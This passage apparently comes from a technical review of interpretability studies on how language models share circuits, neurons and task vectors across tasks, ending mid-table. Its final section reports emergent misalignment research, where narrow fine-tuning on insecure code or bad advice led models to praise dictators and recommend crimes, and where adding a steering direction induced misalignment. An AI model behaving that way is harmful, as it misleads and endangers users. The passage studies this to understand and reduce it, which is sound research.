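The 78 percent is the number of heads in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The 25 shared heads make up 86 percent of the name circuit and 89 percent of the colour circuit. Merullo and colleagues also traced the circuits for two other tasks, completing a range of years and naming a country's capital, and these shared between 17 and 25 percent of their components with the first two circuits. Those figures are percentages of the new circuit alone. They would be about 7 to 10 percent if calculated the same way as the 78 percent. The new circuits also include feed-forward layers, which the main comparison left out. Circuits for different language tasks therefore do not always overlap as much as the first two, and the 78 percent is probably not typical, because the researchers chose the colour task after noticing that its solution resembled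 the name circuit.

Overlap also depends on how many components the experimenter admits. If two circuits each contain a random fraction p of the model's components, their expected overlap is roughly

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

The overlap expected by chance grows with circuit size, from 0.5 percent when each circuit contains 1 percent of the components to 2.6 percent when each contains 5 percent. But *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found that the overlap between the neurons used for arithmetic in symbols, code and word problems first rose and then fell as the researchers included more neurons.

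Comparing only the highest-ranked heads can also miss functions that two tasks share. The name and colour tasks had five of their top ten heads in common in GPT-2 Large, ranked by direct effect on the logits, but none in the larger GPT-2 XL. Yet five of the name task's top ten heads in GPT-2 XL had the same function in the colour task, four as mover heads and one as a negative mover head, although they ranked lower there. Merullo and colleagues suggest that larger models have more routes available, so two tasks are less likely to depend most on the same heads.

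Counting components treats them as equally important, which they rarely are. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, therefore added a functional test. They ran task A while only the connections in task B's circuit kept their normal activity. All other connections received activity from a corrupted version of the prompt, which has a different answer. If m is the model's preference for the right answer, the score is

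F = (m_B − m_corrupted) / (m_normal − m_corrupted)

A score of 1 means that task B's circuit supports task A as well as the full model does. In five language models, the circuits for arithmetic and grammar overlapped little, and each generally performed poorly on the other's tasks. This was also true of two tasks chosen for their similarity: finding the structure of a short sentence and finding which part of a sum to calculate first. However, some circuits with little overlap still supported each other's tasks fairly well, probably because a few shared connections accounted for much of their performance. Kisako and colleagues conclude that circuits with low overlap do not necessarily use independent mechanisms.

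Their results also depended partly on the threshold. They first kept the top 2.5 percent of connections for every task, then tried the smallest circuit that recovered 85 percent of the model's preference on its own task. In Qwen3-8B, the second rule made circuits for spelling out sums less useful for other tasks, apparently because it removed connections that weren't needed for spelling out sums. Arithmetic and grammar remained broadly separate under both rules.

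### When the ablation supplies the answer

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the original name circuit in GPT-2 Small on prompts that the circuit should not be able to solve. In the ordinary prompt, only the giver's name occurs twice, so suppressing the repeated name leaves the right answer. They added a sentence such as "Mary was happy" so that both names occurred twice. In another version, the right name occurred three times and the wrong one twice.

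| Logit difference in favour of the right name | Full model | Original circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Both names occur twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Right name occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain because of how the experimenters isolated it. They replaced the activity on every path outside the circuit with its average. Inside the circuit, the only path from a name to the duplicate-token heads came from the second mention of the giver. After the ablation, these heads could therefore detect that the giver's name was repeated, but not that the other name was also repeated, which was what made the new prompts difficult.

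Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the new prompts. Both new circuits contained the same 26 attention heads as the original, with 10 or 20 connections added to the original 110. The overlap is therefore 100 percent of heads, but 92 or 85 percent of connections. With the added connections, the isolated circuits' preferences fell to 1.62 and 0.97, much closer to the full model's behaviour. Without these few connections, the circuit misrepresents how the model handles the new prompts.

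### When other heads take over

Ablation can also understate a head's role if another head compensates for its loss. Suppose a mover head adds 2 to the logit of the right answer, and a second head adds 1.5 only when the first is inactive. Ablating the first head lowers the logit by just 0.5, so an experimenter might leave it out of the circuit. If the same head has no substitute in another task, ablating it there lowers the logit by the full 2. The head would look specific to the second task, although it normally contributes equally to both.

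Path patching directly to the logits avoids this error because it holds the other heads at their usual activity, so the substitute cannot respond. It measures what a head normally contributes, but it doesn't show whether the model could do the task without that head.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, tested separately what happened when they removed attention heads and when they replaced the heads' activity. They gave Pythia-410M, a small language model, long strings of the symbols A, B and C, and measured how its preference between two answer words changed with the numbers of B and C. They looked for heads whose removal made this effect disappear and whose activity reproduced it when copied between prompts with different counts. In the removal test, sets of 1 to 12 heads accounted for 65.5 to 91.6 percent of the effect, depending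 on the order of the symbols.

They also compared reusing a set of heads with selecting a new one. When they changed the two answer words to "A" and "B", the newly selected sets overlapped by only 39 percent on average with the sets chosen for the original words. The original sets still removed 70 percent of the effect, compared with 86 percent for the new ones, so a set can work fairly well on a new task even when it is rather different from the set selected for that task. With "cat" and "dog" as answers, the original sets removed only 38 percent, compared with 64 percent for the new ones.

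To test whether these heads mattered for ordinary language, the researchers wrote groups of 16 short reports about which of two states an item was in. Some reports affirmed one state and others denied its opposite. Both state words occurred equally often, so the model could not find the answer by counting words. It had to determine whether one state had more support than the other, and was right 77.2 percent of the time.

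| Eight heads removed | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Selected on prompts from the language task | 15.2 |
| Selected only on symbol prompts with yes/no answers | 8.2 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.8 |

The heads selected using the symbolic task clearly had some influence on the language task. But both tasks ended with "yes" or "no", and Li, Khargonekar and Shen note that the heads might help produce those words rather than weigh the evidence. Testing the same heads on a language task with different answer words would help distinguish the two explanations.

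### Arithmetic in digits and in words

If circuit overlap reflects shared skills, it might predict whether a skill in one format carries over to another. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested 13 models on additions and subtractions written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. They looked for the feed-forward neurons responsible for each format, using attribution patching, a fast approximation to copying the activity of one neuron at a time. For a problem x such as 44 + 22 and its counterpart x′, 44 − 22, the score of neuron i is

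(a_i(x) − a_i(x′)) · ∂M/∂a_i

where a_i is the neuron's activity and M is how strongly the model prefers the answer it gave to x over the answer it gave to x′. The derivative is taken on x′. Because both answers are the model's own, the method works even when they are wrong.

The circuit for each format consisted of the top 1 percent of neurons. The models' median accuracy was 87.4 percent with digits but much lower with words.

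| Format | Median accuracy (percent) | Average overlap with the digit circuit (percent) | Correlation of overlap with accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 36.4 | 14.5 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9 | 7.8 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8 | 6.9 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An overlap of 14.5 percent is almost 30 times what the chance formula gives for circuits of this size. It means that about a quarter of the neurons in each circuit also belong to the other.

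The correlations across models are harder to interpret. There are only 13 models, several from the same family, and a generally better model might have both higher accuracy and more overlap. Low accuracy could also cause low overlap, because if a model gets most Italian problems wrong, the neurons behind its answers may not form an arithmetic circuit.

De Varda and colleagues also compared problems within each model, to avoid the differences between models. For every problem written in words, they added up the attribution scores of the neurons in the digit circuit. Problems the model solved had higher totals, with median correlations of 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian. When the total was low, the answer was almost always wrong, but a high total did not guarantee a right one. Attribution scores only approximate the effect of copying the neurons' activity, so the researchers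 also copied it directly. The effect was larger on correctly solved problems in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and it predicted correctness much better for the digit circuit than for random neurons.

A simpler signal, the model's uncertainty about the next token, often predicted correctness as well as the digit circuit did, or better. In Llama-3.1-8B, it explained about as much of the variation as the circuit in English, and considerably more in Spanish and Italian. The circuit measure still added information in all three languages. But like the similarity scores for visual tasks, it does not show that learning one format helped a model learn another.

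### Task vectors

A circuit describes which components a model uses for a task. Other researchers look for the activity that represents the task itself. When a prompt contains several solved examples, such as words paired with their opposites, a language model can often infer the task and solve a new case without further training. A task vector is activity taken from such a prompt that, when copied into a prompt without examples, makes the model perform the task.

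Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, studied these vectors in three Gemma 3 models. Each example had a question and an answer, each introduced by a letter and a colon. The researchers took the residual stream at the colon just before the model had to answer and used it to replace the activity at the same position in a prompt with only a question. They ended the source prompts with an unrelated question so that the vector would represent the task rather than a particular answer. For each task, they used the layer that worked best on 50 test questions, usually near the middle of the model.

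The vectors worked for most of the 14 simple tasks, which included naming capitals and translating words into French. Vectors taken after more examples generally worked better. The exceptions were two tasks that involved counting the colours or fruits in a list. Even after 32 examples, their vectors recovered less than half the accuracy that the examples produced. Perhaps these tasks need information from several tokens or layers, which copying one vector cannot supply.

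The researchers then looked for information about the task at other tokens that every example contained, such as the letters and line breaks. Linear classifiers trained on the activity at these tokens identified the task almost perfectly. They also did well on nine tasks that used the same vocabulary, so differences in wording do not explain the result. But copying the activity from these tokens to the matching positions in another prompt rarely made the model perform the task. A model can thus carry recognisable information about its task throughout a prompt, while the activity that can make it perform the task appears mainly just before the answer.

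Part of this gap may depend on where the experimenters inserted the copied activity. In some tasks, activity from the colon before the question partly worked when copied to the colon before the answer. The earlier colon therefore held some usable information about the task, even though copying its activity to the same position had little effect.

### Two partly overlapping subspaces

Li, Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the task from tokens whose activity did not transfer, then tested them on the colon, whose activity did. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the classifiers identified the simpler tasks perfectly. They identified list operations, such as reversing three words, 75 to 81 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent for guessing. The information that identifies a task therefore has a fairly consistent form at both kinds of token.

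The researchers next found the 20 directions along which the transferable activity varied most. For most simple tasks, 40 to 60 percent of the classifier's direction lay within the subspace they span, compared with 10 to 25 percent for list operations. When the researchers kept only these 20 directions, the classifiers still recognised the simpler tasks about 99 percent of the time, but their accuracy on list operations fell to 35 percent. The subspace that identifies a task therefore only partly overlaps the main subspace of the transferable activity, and the amount of overlap depends on the task.

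These figures do not quite isolate the activity that makes the model perform a task. The 20 directions are those along which activity varies most, and some of that variation may not affect the answer. Copying the activity along only those directions into a new prompt, and then along only the remaining ones, would show which set makes the model perform the task.

Task vectors can also cover only part of a task. In one test, the model had to give the opposite of one word and then name the company behind a product. The vector from the colon before the answer usually restored only the first part. To restore the second, the experimenters had to copy activity from the comma between the two answers. Even then, the three Gemma models got the next answer right only 30 to 46 percent of the time, averaged over several such combined tasks. The vector for finding opposites also differed somewhat depending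 on whether this was the whole task or the first of several, although both versions led to the same first answer.

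## Task-critical neurons in language and vision-language models

Path patching works best with pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and have different one-word answers. Such pairs are hard to construct for a task like describing a photograph. To compare very different tasks, researchers often score every feed-forward neuron for its importance to each task, keep the highest-scoring neurons for each, and measure how much these sets overlap.

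Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, did this for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, two vision-language models (language models that also accept images) with about 7 billion parameters each. The models performed four tasks on the same 12,000 photographs: answering a question about the image, reading text marked with a blue box, writing a one-sentence caption, and finding the right caption among 50 candidates. For the last task, each model answered yes or no to every candidate, and the researchers ranked the captions by the probability of "Yes". They used 7,000 photographs to find the important neurons, 3,000 to test them, and the rest for tuning.

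### Scoring a neuron by what it writes

The experimenters first look for attention heads that matter to the task. They replace one head's output at a time with the average output of the other heads in its layer and measure how far the task score falls. They call the average fall S(h) and keep the 30 most important heads in LLaVA and the 25 most important in Qwen.

They then measure how far each neuron pushes the model towards the right answer. Neuron i has activity z_i and adds z_i d_i to the residual stream, where d_i is a fixed direction. If u_y is the direction that raises the logits of the right answer y, the neuron's contribution is

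c_i = z_i (d_i · u_y)

When an answer has several tokens, u_y is the sum of their directions, scaled to length 1. In captions, rarer words get more weight. The activity comes from the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

Finally, the experimenters replace each important head again and see how much the neuron's contribution falls. The neuron's score is

I_i = Σ_h p_h E[ max(c_i − c_i^(h), 0) ]

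where c_i^(h) is the contribution with head h replaced, and p_h is S(h) divided by the total for all the selected heads.

Suppose two heads have weights of 0.6 and 0.4. A neuron normally contributes 0.8, but only 0.3 without the first head and 0.9 without the second. Its score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Another neuron contributes 2 with or without either head, so it scores zero. The method therefore favours neurons that respond to the output of the important heads, even if other neurons contribute more to the answer.

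It also misses some neurons by design. Replacing a head cannot change a neuron in an earlier layer, so neurons before the first important head always score zero. The score also doesn't count how much a neuron lowers the logits of wrong answers or helps through later layers. Wang, Hu and Jiang found most of the top neurons in the middle and late layers, which may partly reflect these rules.

### Causal and activation rankings disagree

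To test the ranking, the researchers masked the top 1 percent of neurons for each task and measured the fall in performance relative to the original score. They repeated this with several other rankings.

| How the neurons were chosen | Average drop, LLaVA (percent) | Average drop, Qwen (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Head-guided score | 18.38 | 21.91 |
| The same with random heads | 6.88 | 11.56 |
| The same without heads | 5.33 | 8.21 |
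| Average size of activity | 8.89 | 12.02 |
| How often the neuron is active | 7.72 | 7.53 |
| How unpredictably it is active | 3.61 | 0.51 |
| At random | 1.21 | 1.97 |

A neuron can be very active without affecting the answer. If a neuron has an activity of 5 but writes in a direction perpendicular to u_y, it contributes nothing directly. A neuron with an activity of 0.5 contributes 1 if d_i · u_y is 2, yet ranking by activity puts it far below the first neuron. Some active neurons make the right answer less likely, so masking them can help. Masking the neurons with the most unpredictable activity raised Qwen's score on questions by 2.36 percent.

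On the reading task, each of the three activation rankings has the same published drop for both models, to two decimal places. This looks like a copying error, so the exact figures need some caution. The comparison is also uneven because the head-guided method uses the correct answers and the activation rankings don't. Rival methods that use the answers came closer to the head-guided method on the question task. Removing the neurons found by a gradient-based method reduced performance by 20.8 percent in LLaVA and 24.5 percent in Qwen, compared with 27.3 and 36.5 percent for the head-guided score.

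### Fifteen groups of neurons

Each selected neuron falls into one of 2⁴ − 1 = 15 groups, according to which of the four lists it is on. Four groups contain neurons important for only one task, six contain neurons shared by exactly two tasks, four contain neurons shared by three, and one contains neurons shared by all four. Most of the neurons were on a single list. Wang, Hu and Jiang then masked each group separately.

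| Task | Only this task | Most damaging pair | Most damaging triple | All four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaVA | 5.9 | 10.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Reading, LLaVA | 6.5 | 9.8 | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Captions, LLaVA | 6.2 | 5.0 | 14.3 | 3.9 |
| Retrieval, LLaVA | 2.7 | 6.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Questions, Qwen | 14.8 | 26.0 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Reading, Qwen | 9.2 | 12.5 | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Captions, Qwen | 7.4 | 6.1 | 16.1 | 5.3 |
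| Retrieval, Qwen | 1.8 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The figures are percentage drops in performance on the task in each row. For three of the four tasks, masking a group shared by two tasks caused the largest drop. For captions, the largest drop came from masking the group shared with questions and reading. Masking the neurons common to all four tasks never caused the largest drop. Group size does not explain the result, since masking random groups as large as the most damaging shared ones lowered performance by at most 2.3 percent.

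The task-specific groups show a double dissociation that the researchers do not point out. In LLaVA, masking the reading-only neurons lowered reading performance by 6.5 percent and slightly improved captioning. Masking the caption-only neurons lowered captioning performance by 6.2 percent and improved reading by 2 percent. Qwen showed the same pattern.

All the most damaging shared groups included the question task, so Wang, Hu and Jiang describe the neurons used for questions as a hub for the other tasks. The ablations support this less clearly than the lists do. Ablating the neurons that LLaVA uses for both questions and reading lowered performance by 9.8 percent on reading but only 1.3 percent on questions. Ablating the group shared by questions, reading and captions lowered performance by 14.3 percent on captions, 3.1 percent on reading and 1.4 percent on questions. The neurons shared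 by questions and retrieval were the clearest case of neurons that both tasks need, with drops of 10.7 and 6.3 percent. The researchers don't report how ablating a shared group affects the tasks outside it, so we don't know how selective these groups are.

Part of the overlap between questions and retrieval could come from the form of the answers. Retrieval always requires "Yes" or "No", and many of the questions do too, so a neuron that promotes "Yes" might appear on both lists. The researchers checked which words each group of neurons promoted in one example per task. In the retrieval example, the retrieval-only neurons promoted words such as "Yes" and "Match", while the shared neurons promoted words for things in the picture, such as "trains" and "tracks". This counts against answer form as the explanation, but it is only one example. Repeating the analysis without yes-or-no questions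 would be a better test.

The photographs also affect which neurons matter. All 12,000 contained annotated text, which is unusual for ordinary photographs. When the experimenters covered the text with plain patches, the damage to LLaVA's captions from the three-task group fell from 14.3 to 4.4 percent, while the damage from the group shared by questions and captions rose from 5.0 to 11.0 percent. Qwen changed in the same way, so the models apparently use their reading neurons for captions mainly when a photograph contains text.

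Eight groups contain neurons important for questions. In Qwen, the drops from masking each group separately add up to 64 percent, but masking all eight together causes a drop of only 36.5 percent. The effects of some groups evidently overlap, so the separate drops are not shares of a total.

Wang, Hu and Jiang report similar results for the groups on other image collections. However, the largest drop for each task on those collections (36.50, 21.00, 24.80 and 5.35 percent) exactly matches the drop from masking Qwen's complete top 1 percent on the original photographs. This is probably another copying error, so the table is weak evidence that the groups generalise.

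They also tried to improve performance by freezing the model's weights and learning a scaling factor for each of a limited number of neurons from the most damaging shared group. This raised LLaVA's average score from 0.572 to 0.595, whereas scaling random neurons left it at 0.572. Changing the chosen neurons can therefore improve performance as well as harm it, although the gain is small.

### How much overlap chance would produce

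Like circuits, lists of neurons overlap somewhat by chance. LLaVA's language model has 32 layers with 11,008 feed-forward neurons each, or about 352,000 in total, so 1 percent is about 3,520 neurons. If k lists each contain a random fraction p of N neurons, the expected number on all of them is N p^k:

| Number of random 1 percent lists | Expected neurons on all of them |
|---|---|
| 2 | 35 |
| 3 | 0.35 |
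| 4 | 0.0035 |

If the four lists were random, a neuron on one would be absent from the other three with probability 0.99³, or 97 percent. Random lists would therefore look even more specialised than the observed ones, so finding most neurons on only one list is not evidence that tasks have their own neurons. Evidence for specialisation has to come from masking. However, even a few neurons on all four lists are more than chance would produce.

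The chance baseline of 35 shared neurons is somewhat too low, because real lists are not spread evenly over the layers. If every list came from the same half of the network, two of them would share about 70 neurons by chance. A neuron that writes unusually strongly could also appear on every list without serving any particular process the tasks share. Shuffling the lists within each layer would correct for the uneven spread but not for these strong neurons.

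### Why other studies find more sharing, or less

A different group, Wang and colleagues, studied "basic abilities" by examining how 15 language tasks activate neurons in Llama and Qwen models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. They counted a neuron as activated by a task if the magnitude of its average activity on that task exceeded a small threshold. For every task, most activated neurons were also activated by other tasks, and some were activated by all 15.

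The two studies count different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the vision-language one. A neuron that responds to punctuation will be active in almost every language task, whether or not it affects the answers. Overlap also depends on the number of tasks and the length of the lists. With T tasks, if each list is a random fraction p of the neurons, the chance that a neuron on one list is also on at least one other is 1 − (1 − p)^(T−1).

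| Neurons on each list | Shared by chance, 4 tasks | Shared by chance, 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 3 percent | 13 percent |
| 10 percent | 27 percent | 77 percent |
| 30 percent | 66 percent | 99 percent |

If each of 15 tasks activated 10 percent of the neurons, most of the activated neurons would be shared by at least two tasks, even if the tasks had nothing in common. Neurons activated by all 15 are harder to attribute to chance, but they may just respond to any kind of text.

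Even with the same method, models can differ greatly. Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, compared three legal tests with tests of mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation. Their score for a neuron with activity h is

A = h · ∂P(y | x)/∂h

which estimates how much the probability of the right answer y would fall if the neuron's activity were zero. They averaged the score over the training examples for each test and kept the top 0.5 percent.

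| Model | Neurons per list | On all seven lists | Share (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,305 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8,396 | 474 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5,529 | 316 | 5.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4,945 | 359 | 7.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9,338 | 1,310 | 14.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 5,488 | 1,078 | 19.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,570 | 2,055 | 36.9 |

Seven random lists would almost never have a neuron in common, so six of the models clearly have more shared neurons than expected by chance. But "neuron" covers more here than in the vision-language study, including the outputs that attention layers use as queries, keys and values. Many of the top neurons in Llama and GPT-OSS were queries and keys, which looking only at feed-forward neurons would miss.

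The amount of overlap did not predict how far damage spread to other tests. Gemma-3-12B had more neurons on all seven lists than Qwen3-8B, both in number and as a share. Yet suppressing the list for one test in Gemma mostly harmed that test, while in Qwen it brought scores on almost every test close to zero. When the experimenters spared the 316 neurons on all seven of Qwen's lists and suppressed the rest of the list for one test, the damage became mostly specific to that test, which suggests that a few shared neurons can affect performance more than thousands of others.

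The results also depended on the threshold. With the top 1 percent of neurons, suppressing any list reduced scores on nearly all the tests to about zero. With the top 0.5 percent, three of the seven models showed mostly task-specific damage even before the common neurons were removed. With the top 0.3 percent, the Qwen models also showed some task-specific damage.

It is unclear how much of this damage is to legal or mathematical reasoning. The common-sense test offers two answers per question, so guessing would score about 50 percent. Suppressing the selected neurons in Qwen3-8B lowered the score to zero, which suggests that the model stopped giving valid answers. Some intact models also scored well below chance, and suppressing random neurons raised Qwen3-8B's score on a Swiss law test from 14.2 to 43.6 percent. In GPT-OSS, suppressing the neurons selected for common sense raised the score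 from 11 to 23 percent. The experiment may therefore have found neurons that produce an answer in the expected format.

The same problem affects the claim that some neurons serve legal reasoning across countries. The Chinese, American and Swiss law tests had relatively similar lists of neurons, and suppressing the neurons on one list tended weakly to harm performance on the other two tests. But all three tests are multiple-choice, as are the medicine and common-sense tests, whose lists also overlapped substantially with the legal ones in four of the models. Asking legal questions with free-form answers would help separate the effect of the subject from that of the format, though such answers are harder to grade.

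### Does overlap predict generalisation?

If two tasks use the same neurons, training on one might be expected to improve the other. Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, tested this with Llama-2-7B on six classification and six text-generation tasks. They scored each neuron by

R = | ω · ∂L/∂ω |

where ω is the neuron's output and L is the loss. This approximates the change in loss from setting the output to zero. Because of the absolute value, neurons whose removal would help a task can score as highly as neurons whose removal would harm it. Onami and colleagues kept the sign, so their lists exclude harmful neurons.

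Deactivating the top 10 percent of neurons for each task lowered average classification accuracy from 87.7 to 76.0 percent, while deactivating random neurons lowered it to 84.8 percent. The selected neurons are therefore important, but the selection is ten times as large as in the vision-language study.

Leng and Xiong then trained the model on three tasks, updating only the neurons selected for those tasks, and tested it on three others. As they selected more neurons, performance on the test tasks usually rose. The overlap between the neurons selected for the training tasks and those selected for the test tasks also rose, from about 21 percent to 100 percent for tasks of the same type. Training more neurons could by itself explain the improvement, so they ran a control that fixed the number of trained neurons and varied the proportion chosen from those important for the test tasks. The table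 shows the results when they trained 10 percent of the neurons.

| Average score on new tasks | Classification to classification | Generation to generation | Generation to classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.4 | 15.3 | 52.4 |
| Overlap of 10 percent | 80.2 | 31.6 | 78.2 |
| Overlap of 50 percent | 81.5 | 32.7 | 79.0 |
| Overlap of 100 percent | 82.2 | 33.1 | 79.5 |

Performance rose with overlap in all three columns. This is better evidence than a correlation because the experimenters chose which neurons to train. But the effect of overlap is small. Between classification tasks, training raised the score by 27.8 points when the overlap was 10 percent, and increasing the overlap to 100 percent added two more points. Leng and Xiong do not report variation across repeated runs.

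The control also does not show whether the overlap between tasks causes the improvement. Neurons important for the test tasks may be important for language in general, so training them could help with almost any task. Training the same number of neurons selected for an unrelated task would test this.

Overlap also did not predict the direction of transfer. With 10 percent of neurons selected for each task, the overlap was 12.9 percent when the model was trained on classification and tested on generation, and 11.8 percent in the reverse case. Training on generation helped classification a great deal, but training on classification did not help generation, even when the overlap reached 100 percent. Leng and Xiong suggest that learning to produce a single label does not teach a model the harder skill of writing a suitable text.

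These overlaps are also close to chance. Each figure compares the combined neurons of three tasks with those of three others. The formula p/(2 − p) for two random sets gives an expected overlap of about 5 percent if the three lists on each side are identical and 16 percent if they are unrelated. The overlaps of about 21 percent for tasks of the same type exceed this range, but those for tasks of different types do not.

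The experiment also produced some interference. On the three tasks used for training, performance peaked when training updated 70 percent of the neurons for classification and 50 percent for generation, and then fell. When the researchers trained a separate model for each task, performance kept rising with the number of neurons updated. Training the tasks together therefore seems to have caused the decline.

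### Languages as tasks

Translation provides a similar test because some languages are known to be related. In *Neuron Specialization*, Tan, Wu and Monz (2024) studied a network that translates between English and 30 other languages, treating each translation direction as a task. For each task, they counted how often every feed-forward neuron was active, then selected the most active neurons in each layer until these accounted for 95 percent of that layer's activations.

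This keeps about three quarters of the neurons, so random lists would already overlap by about 60 percent. The differences in overlap between languages are therefore more informative than its overall level. Languages from the same family had more neurons in common, even when they use different scripts, as Arabic and Hebrew do. Maltese overlapped with the Romance languages, from which it has borrowed many words. Overlap grew through the layers of the encoder, which processes the source text, and shrank through the decoder, which generates the translation. The network thus seems to process source languages more similarly in later encoder layers and target languages more separately in later decoder layers.

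Tan and colleagues then continued training with only the selected neurons active in each translation direction. Translation quality rose by an average of 1.3 points on BLEU, a standard measure of agreement with human translations. It fell by 0.2 points with randomly chosen neurons, so the selection contained useful information about the languages even though it was based only on activation.

They also measured transfer by comparing the joint network with separate networks trained for ten of the languages. When translating from English, the joint network scored 8.2 points higher than the separate ones on five languages with little training data, but 3.7 points lower on five with a lot. Using the selected neurons increased the gain to 9.8 points and reduced the loss to 1.9.

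Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, looked for neurons that matter for several languages in 20 general language models. They define a neuron as related to a language if removing it changes the model's output by at least a fixed amount for every text in that language. In practice they used a faster method to estimate this from 1,000 sentences per language. If N_ℓ is the set of neurons related to language ℓ, then

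shared = the neurons in N_ℓ for all six languages

exclusive to ℓ = N_ℓ without the shared neurons

The six languages were English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German. The shared neurons made up roughly 0.3 percent of a model's neurons, as did the set exclusive to each language.

The name "exclusive" is misleading, because a neuron that matters for English, French and German but not for the other three languages counts as exclusive to English, to French and to German. Only neurons that matter for all six languages count as shared, so adding a seventh language could move neurons from the shared set to the exclusive sets without any change in the model.

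Among similarly sized models from the same series, newer ones had a higher ratio of shared to exclusive neurons and did better on multilingual tests, with an average correlation of 0.92. Each series contains only a few models, and newer models differ in many other ways, so the correlation does not show that sharing neurons caused the improvement.

Chen and colleagues also deactivated each set of neurons and measured how much worse the model predicted text, per neuron deactivated. By this measure, shared neurons became more important relative to exclusive ones in newer models, which the researchers take as a sign of abstract thought that does not depend on any language. But the ablations show only that the models need the shared neurons to predict text in all six languages. A model could need a neuron for this even if the neuron doesn't represent meaning, for example because it keeps activity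 in later layers at a normal level. One could test for abstract thought by deactivating the shared neurons and checking whether reasoning suffers more than simple tasks such as copying a sentence.

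## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behaviour on unrelated tasks

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated tasks. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about other subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Unlike the transfer between languages that people hope for when they train a multilingual model, this transfer is unwanted, and several groups have looked inside fine-tuned models for the shared representation responsible for it.

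### Which data cause the spread

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that the original rate of misaligned answers was 20 percent on eight selected questions, but only 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes nonsense.

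The most informative control used nearly the same code but presented it as material for a security course. Fine-tuning on this version produced little broad misalignment, so the apparent intention behind the code matters more than the code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that the affected models can still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so they had not simply become willing to do anything.

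Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI with advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they generated correct answers, obviously wrong ones and subtly wrong ones. Training GPT-4o on any of the sets of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. When a user asked how to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

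Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on a reasoning model, even without showing it examples of wrong answers. A reward carries much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suspect that training uses a representation the model already has.

Nadaf contrasts two explanations. In the first, bad answers are evidence about what kind of author wrote them. The model represents the author the same way for every topic, so changing that representation affects them all. In the second, training changes whatever directions help with the narrow task, and some of these happen to affect other behaviour. The first explanation implies that the connection between topics exists before fine-tuning.

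### A direction computed from two averages

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, looked for a single direction that carries the effect. They collected aligned and misaligned answers from a fine-tuned model and subtracted the average activity for one group from the average for the other:

v = mean activity (misaligned answers) − mean activity (aligned answers)

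Let v̂ be this direction scaled to length 1, and h the activity at some token. There are two ways to intervene:

steering: h′ = h + αv̂

ablation: h′ = h − (v̂ · h) v̂

Steering, like copying a task vector, tests whether part of a model's activity is enough to produce a behaviour. Adding the direction made the original model misaligned, and ablating it made misaligned models more aligned, including those fine-tuned on other data.

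They also studied a model with very few trained parts. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it. In the smallest version the addition is b aᵀ, where a and b are vectors, so the adapter adds

b (a · h)

to the layer's output. Its whole contribution at a token is a single number times a fixed direction, which makes it unusually easy to inspect. Nine such adapters were enough to make a 14-billion-parameter model broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice. Soligo and colleagues found that six contributed to misalignment in general and two mainly to misalignment on medical topics. Training had therefore produced something like shared and private parts without a designer asking for them, although Wang and colleagues describe the result more cautiously, as adapters that may be specialised.

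Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked which attention heads move activity along misalignment directions. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. They then copied the head outputs from each fine-tuned version into the original model, one head at a time, and measured how far each moved the activity towards the misalignment direction.

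Three heads were among the top five in all three models. With 368 candidates, three random lists of five would share about 0.001 heads on average. The experimenters then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model.

| Misaligned answers (percent) | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9 | 50.7 | 41.7 |
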